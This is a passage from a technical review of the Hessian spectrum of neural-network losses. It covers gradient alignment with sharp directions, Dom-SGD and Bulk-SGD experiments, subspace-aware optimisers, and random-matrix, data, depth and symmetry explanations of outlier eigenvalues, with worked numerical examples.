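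One calculation by Gur-Ari and colleagues suggests, contrary to their own claim, that the gradient should drift into the bulk. After a small step of gradient descent, the new gradient is approximately (I − η Hess)g, where I is the identity matrix, so its components in the sharpest directions shrink fastest. They rejected this conclusion, partly because the bulk directions are exactly flat in their solvable model, a softmax regression on two tight clusters. The gradient has no component in an exactly flat direction, so it cannot drift there. In a real network, however, many bulk eigenvalues are small but nonzero.

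### The opposite reading

Ghorbani and colleagues reproduced the gradient's concentration in the outlier directions in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, but they considered it harmful. They compared the Hessian with Σ, the second moment of the loss gradients, calculated from batches. Throughout training, the outlier subspace of Σ contained 99% of the squared length of the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors. The loss therefore curves most in the directions in which gradients are largest and most variable.

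They argued that a gradient concentrated in so few directions makes little progress in the flatter ones, where much of the path to the optimum lies. As evidence, they measured the angle between the gradient and the line from the current weights to the weights at the end of training. The two were almost perpendicular without batch normalisation, whereas with it the gradient was less concentrated and pointed more towards the final weights.

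This evidence shows that the gradient poorly predicts where training ends up, but not that the gradient's concentration in the outlier directions slows training. The share of the gradient in the flat directions can be small even if its component there has not shrunk.

### Proofs for simple models

Alignment with the outlier directions has been proved in some simple models, but for the weights rather than the gradient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, studied SGD on inputs drawn from Gaussian clusters, using each example once.

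Their first model is a logistic regression with k classes, one cluster per class, and linearly independent cluster centres. E is zero, so the Hessian equals G. The analysis takes the input dimension d to infinity, with a learning rate of at most order 1/d. After a number of steps proportional to the inverse of the learning rate, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its block of the Hessian, and the same holds for its block of Σ. The remaining error shrinks as the clusters get tighter.

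This is because the cluster centres approximately span both the weights and the outlier eigenvectors. If the clusters had no spread, every gradient would be a linear combination of the centres, and the penalty on large weights would gradually erase the part of the random initial weights outside their span.

The second model has two classes with two clusters each. One class has centres μ and −μ, and the other has ν and −ν, so no linear classifier can separate them. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit's weights align with the top two eigenvectors of their block, and the output weights align with the top four of theirs. In a wide network, the four outliers in the output layer appear only during training. SGD sometimes settles on a poor classifier that misses some of the clusters. The output layer then has fewer than four outliers, but the weights still align with them,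 so alignment does not show that training has succeeded.

The cluster centres are the only thing for these models to learn, and they also produce the outlier eigenvalues. The useful directions are therefore the same as the sharp directions by construction, which may not be true of a deep network.

### Confining the updates to one subspace

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran the experiment that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left open. They trained a fully connected tanh network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional ReLU network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a two-class sentiment dataset. All three used squared loss and batches of 50.

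They measured alignment as |g_top|/|g|, without the squares. Once a running average of this ratio exceeded 0.95, they switched to one of two modified updates and recomputed the dominant subspace at every step:

- Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace.
- Bulk-SGD keeps only the part in the bulk subspace.

With Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and even rose slowly in long runs. The weights stayed close to where they had been at the switch. With Bulk-SGD, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, although the update had lost most of its length. (At an alignment of 0.95, the bulk part of the gradient is 31% as long as the whole.)

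At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had much to learn. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss, and with VGG11 and ResNet8 on the CIFAR-10 subset. On the full MNIST dataset, Bulk-SGD matched SGD's test accuracy, but Dom-SGD did not.

Song and colleagues traced the alignment to the noise in SGD. They trained the fully connected network with SGD for 20,000 steps and then switched to using the full training set at every step. The alignment quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly. Switching from full-batch training to SGD quickly restored the alignment. Using smaller batches or adding random noise to full-batch updates also increased it.

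From the same starting point, the two methods also followed nearly the same path through weight space. The gradient therefore pointed in almost completely different directions at nearby points, and its direction had little to do with where training was going. Without noise and at a small learning rate, the gradient drifts into the bulk, as the calculation with (I − η Hess)g predicts.

### A valley with numbers

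A simple loss explains how a network can have a gradient that points one way and make its progress in another. Song and colleagues used

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

which is a valley with steep sides. The curvature is 1,000 across the valley, in the direction of x, and 1 along it, in the direction of y. The x-axis is the dominant subspace and the y-axis is the bulk.

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so its alignment with the dominant subspace is 0.999. But most of the remaining loss is in the y direction, which contributes 0.125 of the total 0.175.

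The next table shows full-batch gradient descent from this point with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999.

| Part of the gradient used | Loss at the start | After 10 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.017 |
| dominant part only | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| bulk part only | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.067 |

In the first few steps, the dominant part produces all the visible drop in loss, as Gur-Ari and colleagues expected. After that, it cannot reduce the loss further. The bulk part makes no visible difference in ten steps but removes most of the loss in 10,000. However, it leaves x at 0.01, so in this example it cannot bring the loss below 0.05 alone.

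To see why the gradient keeps pointing across the valley, which the table doesn't explain, suppose there are two batches with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random at each step. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds or subtracts 0.01y. The shrinking and the random changes balance when x is typically about 2.3% of y in size, or 0.0115 at y = 0.5. The weights are then only slightly off the valley floor, but the slope across the valley is typically about 23 times as steep as the slope along it. This ratio holds as y shrinks, halving about every 6,900 steps.

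With noise, a step in the dominant direction can even raise the loss. For SGD on a quadratic loss, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the learning rates at which steps in either subspace reduce the expected loss. For a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let s be the distance from the minimum and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. The learning rate then has to be less than

2λs² / (λ²s² + σ²)

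At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, this limit is about 0.00008 across the valley and 0.4 along it. A learning rate of 0.0001 is above the limit across the valley, but 4,000 times smaller than the limit along it.

In the valley example, training is slow because the steep sides require a small learning rate, not because the gradient is concentrated in the steep direction. At y = 0.5, the slope along the valley is 0.5 whether x is 0 or 0.01, so moving off the valley floor reduces that slope's share of the gradient but not its size. This is consistent with the Bulk-SGD experiments, in which removing the dominant part of the update left the speed of training about the same.

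Gur-Ari and colleagues had suggested applying Newton's method within the dominant subspace alone. In the valley, this would jump straight to x = 0 and then stop, with y unchanged.

At the edge of stability, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without noise, because the weights oscillate in the sharpest directions. Song and colleagues repeated their test in this regime, using full-batch gradient descent on the fully connected network. The loss again stopped falling when they used only the dominant part of the gradient, and kept falling when they used only the bulk part. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave the same result.

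### Momentum and Adam

If progress runs along the valley, a good optimiser should take larger steps in that direction. Song and colleagues tested this by calculating an effective learning rate for each subspace. This rate is the length of the update along the gradient's component in that subspace, divided by the length of that component. For plain gradient descent, both rates equal the ordinary learning rate. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps.

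| Optimiser | Fully connected, dominant | Fully connected, bulk | Transformer, dominant | Transformer, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0012 | 0.1005 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.3317 | 0.4021 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0356 | 0.7301 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum adds nine-tenths of the previous step to each new one, so a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to ten times its normal effect. This matches the bulk rate of 0.1005. If the gradient reverses at every step, it mostly cancels itself.

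Adam's other component, rescaling each parameter's step, has a less consistent effect. Without momentum, it made the bulk rate 14 times the dominant rate in the transformer but only 1.2 times in the fully connected network. Across the few optimisers compared, higher bulk rates correlated with faster training, but this does not show how much of Adam's advantage comes from the bulk.

### Why leaving out the sharp directions can fail

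If the dominant part only adds oscillation, removing it should allow a much larger learning rate. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tested this in small networks with squared loss. After 6,000 steps of SGD on 5,000 MNIST images, they switched to Bulk-SGD and raised the learning rate. The loss fell faster than with SGD at the same rate, but training later became unstable.

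They also used Bulk-SGD from the first step. The table gives test accuracy for a fully connected ReLU network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the Hessian estimated from 5,000 examples.

| Learning rate | SGD | 1 direction removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.67% | 39.46% | 38.55% | 37.57% |
| 0.05 | 39.67% | 39.60% | 38.38% | 35.88% |
| 0.1 | 40.84% | 40.81% | 39.53% | 32.52% |

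In this network, removing more directions lowered accuracy, most of all at the highest learning rate. The results were also erratic. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten directions removed, accuracy was 29.74% when the Hessian came from 500 examples and 40.02% when it came from 200. At a learning rate of 0.001, a convolutional network did slightly better with Bulk-SGD (42.43%) than with SGD (41.98%).

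The instability probably arises because nothing limits the sharpness. The top eigenvalues rose and then levelled off with SGD, but with Bulk-SGD they kept rising and the gradient norm grew. Song and colleagues likewise found that Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness and that Bulk-SGD raised it faster than SGD did. Oscillation across the valley therefore seems to reduce the sharpness, as it does at the edge of stability.

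Training without the k sharpest directions is still stable only if the next eigenvalue stays below about 2/η. Zakarin and Singh found that eigenvalues outside the dominant subspace also rose, so the largest of them could eventually cross that threshold.

When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, the network kept improving until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower than SGD during this early phase. The dominant directions therefore contribute to learning at the start of training, before the weights reach the valley floor. For most switching points, however, Bulk-SGD ended with a lower training loss than SGD.

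Zakarin and Singh tried many combinations of step sizes for the dominant and bulk subspaces on CIFAR-10. Larger bulk steps gave the lowest training losses, but the highest test accuracies came from combinations that favoured the dominant subspace. Some that favoured the bulk were also competitive. The networks were small and reached only modest accuracy, so this is weak evidence that sharp directions help a network generalise.

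Zakarin and Singh also connected the two subspaces to G and E by comparing the squared lengths of Gv and Ev for each dominant eigenvector v. After the early part of training, G accounted for nearly all of the curvature in these directions, so the steep sides of the valley come from G. This held for tanh under both squared loss and cross-entropy, and for ReLU under squared loss. They suggested that E shapes the bulk subspace, but these measurements don't test that. Squaring gives the outliers most of the weight, so a small total for E is weak evidence about the small eigenvalues.

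### Optimisers that treat the two subspaces differently

An optimiser can also scale the dominant and bulk parts separately instead of removing the dominant part. *BSFA* (2025) tests this with a two-dimensional dominant subspace. After 4,000 steps of SGD, it multiplies the dominant part of each update by one factor and the bulk part by another. Reducing the dominant factor made training smoother, and changing the bulk factor markedly changed its speed. The same happens in the valley, where multiplying only the y part of each full-batch step by 100 halves y in about 69 steps instead of 6,900, while the steps across the valley stay stable.

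Finding the outlier eigenvectors during training takes a lot of computation. *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients of individual examples instead of the Hessian. At each step, it subtracts the batch's mean gradient from each example's gradient and updates a running estimate of the k directions in which the differences are largest. It then removes those directions from the mean gradient before passing it to the optimiser.

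To justify this, Nicolas and colleagues equate the covariance of the loss gradients with G, although the covariance is much smaller than G once a network fits its training set closely. But DOME needs only the directions, and the 99% overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues measured suggests that the directions can agree even if the sizes differ.

An outdated estimate does less harm to a method that removes noisy directions than to one that keeps only a few supposedly useful directions. The first lets some noise through but can continue training, while the second stops learning.

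This filtering mainly helps when gradients are distorted further afterwards. Suppose a privacy rule limits every gradient to length 1. In the valley, the gradient (10, 0.5) would shrink to about (0.999, 0.05), which cuts the useful part tenfold. If the optimiser removes the x part first, the remaining (0, 0.5) is within the limit and doesn't shrink. Nicolas and colleagues tested compression, which reduces the data that computers exchange during training. They report that DOME made training more robust to aggressive compression, and that it did no harm without compression, even though it removed most of the gradient's length.

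The same division appears when several computers train one model together. In Local SGD, each worker takes several steps on its own before all of them average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) starts from saved points in such a run and projects each round's averaged update onto one of the two subspaces. The loss stalled or diverged when only the dominant part was kept, while training with only the bulk part closely matched standard Local SGD and was sometimes slightly faster. Averaging over workers therefore doesn't make the dominant part sufficient for learning.

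### Small subspaces that work, and a different bulk

A network can still learn in a small number of directions. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ResNet8 trained on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions lost no test accuracy. That subspace came from the path of an earlier training run, so it contained the directions in which the weights had moved. In the valley, the corresponding direction would be close to the y-axis, whereas the top eigenvector of the Hessian is the x-axis.

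*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports a result that seems to contradict Song and colleagues. Training failed when the weights could move only within the "bulk", unless that subspace had about 4,000 dimensions. Outside the bulk, a few hundred to a thousand dimensions were enough.

The disagreement arises because "bulk" refers to a different matrix in that paper, the training Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. Its singular values measure how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change to the initial weights. The bulk consists of directions with singular values close to 1, in which training leaves such a change almost unaltered. Directions with smaller values belong to the stable subspace, and those with larger values belong to the chaotic subspace.

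On a quadratic loss, T steps of gradient descent multiply an initial change along an eigenvector by (1 − ηλ)^T. The next table uses the valley's learning rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, and adds a flat direction and one with negative curvature.

| Eigenvalue of the Hessian | Factor after training | Subspace of the Hessian | Subspace of the training Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | dominant | stable |
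| 1 | 0.37 | bulk | stable |
| 0 | 1.00 | bulk | bulk |
| −1 | 2.72 | bulk | chaotic |

The direction along the valley, with eigenvalue 1, is in the bulk of the Hessian but not that of the training Jacobian. Only the direction with eigenvalue 0 is in both. Gradient descent cannot reduce the loss in an exactly flat direction, so a network restricted to such directions would not learn. Bulk-SGD works because the Hessian's bulk also contains gently sloping directions.

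## Explanations from random matrices, data, depth and symmetry, 2017–2026

Class means in G explain why a classifier has about as many outliers as classes. They don't explain why so many other eigenvalues are near zero, or why regression networks can also have outliers. Four other explanations start from random matrices, the training data, network depth and symmetry, respectively. Each calculates a spectrum from a simplified model, so its usefulness depends on which of its simplifications hold in real networks.

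### Random matrices for G and E

In *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (2017), Pennington and Bahri calculated the Hessian's spectrum at critical points by treating its two parts, G and E, as random matrices. They used squared loss and assumed independent, normally distributed data and weights. Under these assumptions, G is a Wishart matrix with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, and E is a Wigner matrix with a semicircle spectrum. They also assumed that the eigenvectors of G and E are unrelated, so the two spectra alone determine the Hessian's spectrum.

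The result depends on two numbers, the loss and the ratio φ of parameters to data points. The residuals weight E, so the radius of its semicircle grows as the square root of the loss. If φ is less than 1, all eigenvalues of G lie above some positive value. At low loss the semicircle is too narrow for E to push any of them below zero, so every critical point is a minimum.

Negative eigenvalues appear above a threshold loss. Pennington and Bahri predicted that, while there are few of them, their number grows as the 3/2 power of the loss's excess over this threshold, and simulations agreed. The exponent comes from the lower edge of the spectrum, where the density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge. The number of eigenvalues below zero therefore grows as the 3/2 power of how far the edge has moved past zero.

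If φ is greater than 1, G has zero eigenvalues, and a randomly oriented E has negative curvature in some of G's null directions. The model then has no minima with nonzero loss. Geiger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting dimensions, but when the spectrum of E is symmetric, their argument requires more than two parameters per example, while assuming random orientation lowers that threshold to one.

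The model has no outliers, because both spectra end at sharp edges and so does the spectrum of their sum.

### Where the measurements disagree

*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) compared these assumptions with the measured spectra of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. The network has about 15 million parameters, or roughly three parameters for every pair of image and class. If G were a Wishart matrix with this ratio, two-thirds of its eigenvalues would be zero. The rest would lie in a band away from zero, with the largest only about 14 times the smallest.

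The measured G had no such gap. Its largest outlier was 6.87, but apart from the outliers, nearly all of its spectrum was close to zero, and the density fell rapidly away from zero. E also departed from the semicircle, with a sharp peak at zero and a quickly falling density, a shape closer to the heavy tail that Papyan had measured.

Papyan had found no outliers in E, but Granziol found small ones. No eigenvalue of E was larger than about 0.13 in absolute value, so by Weyl's inequality E could move an eigenvalue of G by at most that amount. The largest outliers of the Hessian therefore still came from G.

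The network's finite size cannot explain a mismatch this large. Known convergence rates imply deviations of order M^(−1/4) from the limiting laws, where M is the number of parameters. For ten million parameters, that is about 2%.

In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues modeled the whole Hessian as a Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble, a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries. They concluded that the local minima of large networks all have similar loss. Their proof requires the extreme eigenvalues to stay very close to the edge of the semicircle with overwhelming probability. Granziol showed that outliers invalidate this step, and that even unequal variances among the entries weaken it.

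He found a better match with products of several random matrices, which resemble the products of weight matrices in a deep network. Their eigenvalues cluster near zero, and some are exactly zero if the matrices are rectangular. For a product of l square matrices, the density falls as |λ|^(−2+2/l), which approaches an inverse square as l grows. This formula fitted the measured spectrum of E closely, but it only weakly explains it, because the formula describes the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix, while E is symmetric and has real eigenvalues.

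### Outliers that leave the bulk

Spiked models are random matrices with a few large eigenvalues added, used to calculate which of those eigenvalues remain visible. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* applies them to the Hessian of a single batch, written as the Hessian of the full dataset plus sampling noise. The full Hessian is assumed to have low rank, and the noise has a semicircle spectrum with radius R. The BBP transition then applies with sampling noise in place of E. An outlier λ of the full Hessian appears in the batch Hessian at λ + R²/(4λ), but only if λ > R/2.

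When the dataset is much larger than the batch, R is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In the next table, the full-data outlier is 10, and R is assumed to be 16 at a batch size of 128.

| Batch size | Edge of the noise, R | Outlier in the batch Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | none |
| 128 | 16 | 16.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 11.6 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 10.4 |

Larger batches therefore reduce the sharpness at each step, but only until it approaches the full-data value. The model predicts that the largest stable learning rate for SGD rises roughly in proportion to the batch size and then levels off. For Adam with its usual small damping constant, which keeps the divisors away from zero, it predicts that this rate scales with the square root of the batch size. Experiments with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 supported both predictions.

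This model explains how sampling changes the outliers but not why they exist. Its bulk consists of sampling noise, which vanishes when the batch is the whole training set, whereas the bulk in Papyan's spectra is a property of the full-data Hessian. Fort and Ganguli also linked their random model of G to the BBP transition, but they assumed the class structure, with one fixed vector per logit.

### The spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues

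Random-matrix theory also predicts how far apart neighbouring eigenvalues are, and this prediction can hold even if the overall density is wrong. In the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble, eigenvalues repel each other. If s is the spacing between neighbours, scaled to have an average of 1, its density is approximately

(π/2) s · exp(−πs²/4)

This is zero at s = 0. Only about 0.8% of spacings are below 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently.

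Baskerville (2021), in *Applicability of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*, reported excellent agreement between such local statistics and the Hessians of several architectures on several datasets. The paper's model of the loss allows for outliers and many zero eigenvalues. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, used these local statistics to build a more realistic model of the Hessian.

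The main assumption in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) is that the eigenvectors of the noise are spread evenly over all directions, as they are in many kinds of random matrix. From this it derives the rule for adding two spectra and the effect of batch size on outliers, without assuming a semicircular spectrum. This makes the spiked models more plausible, but the outliers are still an input. Very different matrices also have the same local spacings, so agreement in those spacings can't be used to determine whether an eigenvalue comes from G or E.

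### Class sizes and sharpness in linear networks

Linear networks are simple enough that their outliers can be calculated from the data instead of assumed. In their 2026 study of how the spectrum depends on data, Singh and colleagues did this for linear networks of any depth and width under squared loss. They used G alone, because E shrinks as the network fits its data. Their exact formulas also require whitened inputs, which means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same mean square, taken to be 1 below.

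The formulas use the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. With two layers, each eigenvalue of G is the sum of one squared singular value from each layer. In the two-parameter network at a = b = 1, this gives 1 + 1 = 2, the sharpness found earlier. A previous formula by other researchers used the larger of the two squares instead of their sum, which would give 1. Singh and colleagues think the earlier formula differs because its derivation ignored the interactions between layers.

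For deeper networks, they assume that the layers are balanced, so that all L layers have the same singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with matching directions. Each pair of singular values then gives the eigenvalue

λᵢⱼ = σᵢ^(2(L−1)) + σᵢ^(2(L−2)) σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2(L−1))

with one term per layer. If σᵢ and σⱼ are equal, the sum is Lσ^(2(L−1)).

The labels determine the singular values. If the network fits perfectly and the labels are one-hot, σᵢ^(2L) is the share of examples in class i. The sharpness is therefore L·α^(1−1/L), where α is the share of the largest class. When the fit is imperfect, this value is an upper limit on the sharpness of the best linear fit.

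| Layers | Ten equal classes, α = 0.1 | Half the data in one class, α = 0.5 | All data in one class, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.38 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 4.36 | 8 |

A dataset with a dominant class thus leads to a sharper solution, although it should be easier to learn. This conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that simpler datasets lead to lower peak sharpness. They also found that sharpness rises with the number of examples, but in this theory sharpness does not depend on it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the training dynamics, which they did not model, may explain this second disagreement.

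They tested the prediction by training four-layer networks on 5,000 images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 while varying the share of one class. With whitened images, sharpness rose with that share, whether training started from balanced weights or ordinary random ones. Tanh networks behaved similarly. With raw images, sharpness did not vary consistently with the class share. The shape of the input distribution probably matters more there, so the result is weak evidence about class balance in ordinary training.

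For a two-layer network with whitened inputs, the trace is the number of outputs times the sum of squared first-layer weights, plus the number of inputs times the sum of squared second-layer weights. On CIFAR-10, the trace and the squared norm of the weights changed in very similar ways during training. This suggests that curvature often falls and then rises because the weights first shrink as the outputs align with the labels, then grow as the network fits the labels.

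The theory predicts the number of outliers less accurately. With ten equal classes, all 100 pairs of class-related singular values give the same largest eigenvalue, whereas real classifiers have about ten outliers. Whitening may explain the mismatch, because it removes the large mean of the raw inputs, which would otherwise produce about one outlier per output.

Singh and colleagues also state that at most q² eigenvalues are nonzero in a balanced network, where q is the smallest layer size, counting the input and output. This limit is too low. For 784 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer narrower than 10, the limit would be 100, but the exact rank that Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived in 2021 is 7,840. The count omits the 10 × 774 = 7,740 pairs in which one singular value is zero. The formula gives each of these pairs the eigenvalue σ^(2(L−1)), because only one term of the sum remains.

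### A gap that grows with depth

The omitted eigenvalues form the lower of two clusters in *Depth, Not Data*, which also studies linear networks with balanced layers, whitened inputs and squared loss. The target is a rank-r matrix whose nonzero singular values are all equal, so no relevant direction in the data is stronger than another. In the simplest case, every weight matrix has r nonzero singular values, all equal to μ. G then has r² eigenvalues equal to Lμ^(2(L−1)) and a larger number that are exactly L times smaller.

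For example, a three-layer network with a rank-2 target and inputs and outputs of size 5 uses two of the five input directions and two of the five output directions. Each of the 25 input-output pairs of directions gives one eigenvalue, which depends on how many layers can change the connection between the two directions.

| Input direction | Output direction | Pairs | Layers that can change the connection | Eigenvalue |
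|---|---|---|---|---|
| used | used | 4 | all three | 3μ⁴ |
| unused | used | 6 | only the first | μ⁴ |
| used | unused | 6 | only the last | μ⁴ |
| unused | unused | 9 | none | 0 |

The first layer does not pass on an unused input direction, so changing a later layer has no effect on it. Likewise, changing an earlier layer has no effect on an unused output direction. Changing any layer can alter the connection between a used input direction and a used output direction, and the three contributions to its curvature add.

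There are therefore 4 eigenvalues of 3μ⁴ and 12 of μ⁴. As training converges, μ approaches 1, and the two clusters approach 3 and 1. If both hidden layers also have size 5, the network has 75 parameters, and the other 59 eigenvalues are zero.

Both clusters come from G, since E decays exponentially as the loss falls. The paper calls the lower cluster the "bulk" and leaves out the 59 zeros, which are the bulk in the usual sense. The result concerns a gap within the spectrum of G, so it doesn't conflict with attributing the bulk to E.

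Simulations matched the theory. With three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and a target of rank 4, the clusters contained 16 and 72 eigenvalues, and the ratio between the eigenvalues in the two clusters was about 3. When a tanh followed each layer, this ratio still tracked the depth from two to seven layers.

The title overstates the case against data. The proof shows that a gap doesn't require unequal variances in the inputs, but the target must leave some directions unused. If the target in the example had rank 5, all 25 eigenvalues would be 3μ⁴ and there would be no lower cluster. A factor of L is also far too small to explain the main gap in real spectra. It would be 16 for a 16-layer network, but in the VGG-16 that Granziol and colleagues measured, the largest eigenvalue was over 20,000 times the size of the node at −0.0003, which represented more than a third of the spectrum.

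The data and depth accounts are consistent, since both clusters follow from the formula for λᵢⱼ. For L = 3, λᵢⱼ is 3μ⁴ when both singular values are μ, and μ⁴ when one is μ and the other is zero.

### Repeated eigenvalues and broken symmetry

The equal eigenvalues in the last example come from symmetry, because the used directions are interchangeable. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix for three interchangeable classes, with 2 in every diagonal position and 0.5 everywhere else, has the eigenvalue 3 once, for the direction in which all classes change together, and 1.5 twice. With k interchangeable classes, one eigenvalue has multiplicity k − 1, meaning that it occurs k − 1 times. If the diagonal changes to 2.1, 2 and 1.9, the classes are no longer quite interchangeable, and the repeated eigenvalue splits into 1.56 and 1.44, while the other stays close to 3.

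Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proposes that the outliers of trained networks arise when the repeated eigenvalues of a more symmetric network split. He compares a network with a similar but more symmetric reference, finds the repeated eigenvalues there, and then calculates how they split when he restores the original setting. To build the reference, he may change the data, the architecture or the way of measuring distances between parameters.

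For k Gaussian clusters with random centres, the reference uses the nearest set of perpendicular centres of equal length. The clusters are then interchangeable, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of multiplicity k − 1. With the original centres, this eigenvalue splits into k − 1 outliers. In the example with k = 15, the bias-free three-layer ReLU network has 1,800 weights, but at the reference only 2k − 1 = 29 eigenvalues stay well away from zero as the problem grows.

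In the two-cluster problem from 2016, with centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data unchanged. At the minima that Arjevani studies, the first layer treats both coordinates alike. The loss therefore has the same curvature along any two small changes to the first-layer weights that differ only by this swap, even if the other weights have no symmetry.

The smallest network for this problem has 18 parameters, and its Hessian at these minima has 12 zero and 6 positive eigenvalues. Requiring its two output biases to be equal leaves 17 parameters, and the positive eigenvalues then form three pairs of equal values. Letting the biases differ splits two of these pairs, and the larger of the two becomes the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun observed. The extra parameter adds one row and column to the Hessian, so Cauchy's interlacing theorem limits how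 far the eigenvalues can move.

Symmetry determines how often an eigenvalue repeats but not its size. Arjevani estimates the size from how strongly each group of parameter directions aligns with the data. Many directions align only weakly and contribute small positive eigenvalues to the bulk.

Averaging over random starting weights also produces symmetry, because every hidden unit then has the same distribution. With h units in each hidden layer, the averaged Hessian in the two-cluster problem has an eigenvalue that repeats at least (h − 1)² times and is at most of order 1/h. From this he proves that, with high probability, nearly all the Hessian eigenvalues of a single wide random network are close to zero. Sagun and colleagues had observed this in 2017, but their explanation covered only networks near a minimum.

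The evidence from real data is less direct. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, the hidden features developed an approximate symmetry between the ten digits. The eigenvalues for the last one or two layers formed narrow bands only when Arjevani measured the size of parameter changes in a way that respects this symmetry. With the ordinary measure, they formed wider clusters. His examples of deeper networks are mostly short previews, and the most detailed is a simplified AlexNet with one channel per convolutional layer and no biases.

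### Comparing the accounts

The next table compares the accounts on four questions.

| Account | Number of outliers | Size of outliers | Source of the zeros | Very small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | none, or chosen in advance | shifted upwards by noise | too few examples, or assumed low rank | outside the large-size limit |
| Data | C² equal top eigenvalues for C equal classes | L·α^(1−1/L) | weight changes that don't affect the output | exact under its assumptions |
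| Depth | r² for a target of rank r | L times the lower cluster | weight changes that don't affect the output | exact under its assumptions |
| Symmetry | k − 1 for k Gaussian clusters | calculated from alignment with the data | redundant parameters | exact with 18 parameters |

The symmetry account fits well with the class-mean account. Class means explain why the outlier eigenvalues are large, and symmetry between classes explains why they are similar in size. In the earlier three-class example with centres at 120°, the outlier has multiplicity k − 1 = 2. Centres with unequal lengths or angles split this pair into two distinct eigenvalues. Unequal class sizes also break the symmetry.

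Spiked models describe only how noise affects the outliers, so they are compatible with any explanation of the outliers' origin. Exactly repeated eigenvalues would have zero spacing, which eigenvalue repulsion makes very rare, so the measured spacings suggest that any symmetry that would produce such repeats is broken in trained networks.

The clearest conflict is over the number of outliers: the linear theories predict C² or r², while classifiers have about C. The difference probably comes from the theories' whitened inputs, but no one has tested this by counting the outliers of the same network with and without whitening.

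The accounts also differ in how easily they can be tested. The linear formulas make numerical predictions, which failed on raw images. The symmetry account is harder to test on a large network because one must first find a suitable reference. Choosing that reference after seeing the spectrum would weaken the explanation.

### The objection to the rank argument

Sagun and colleagues had explained many of the zeros by the limited number of training examples, which limits the rank of G. Arjevani objects that the near-zero bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution and so corresponds to unlimited data. In the network with 18 parameters and two classes, the limit on rank no longer forces any eigenvalue to be zero once there are 18 examples, but 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are zero with unlimited data.

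*Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* had already raised a version of this problem. For ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, the limit on the rank of G is about 1.3 billion, over a hundred times the number of parameters in ResNet-18. The paper argues instead that the number of neurons limits the rank.

This objection refutes the rank argument as a general explanation of the bulk, but it does not affect the decomposition into G and E. The number of examples sets only an upper limit on the rank of G, which can be low for other reasons, for example because many weight changes in a linear network leave the computed function the same.

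The outliers in Arjevani's main examples also come from G. In the two-cluster problem, the network's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the slopes p − y average to zero for every input and E is zero for the expected loss.

His regression example shows that the number of outputs or classes does not always predict the number of outliers. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is the sum of their positive parts. The network has a single output, but the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. The fit is perfect, so E is zero and all the outliers come from G. The mean gradient of one output can account for only one of them, so the rest must come from variation in the gradient between examples.

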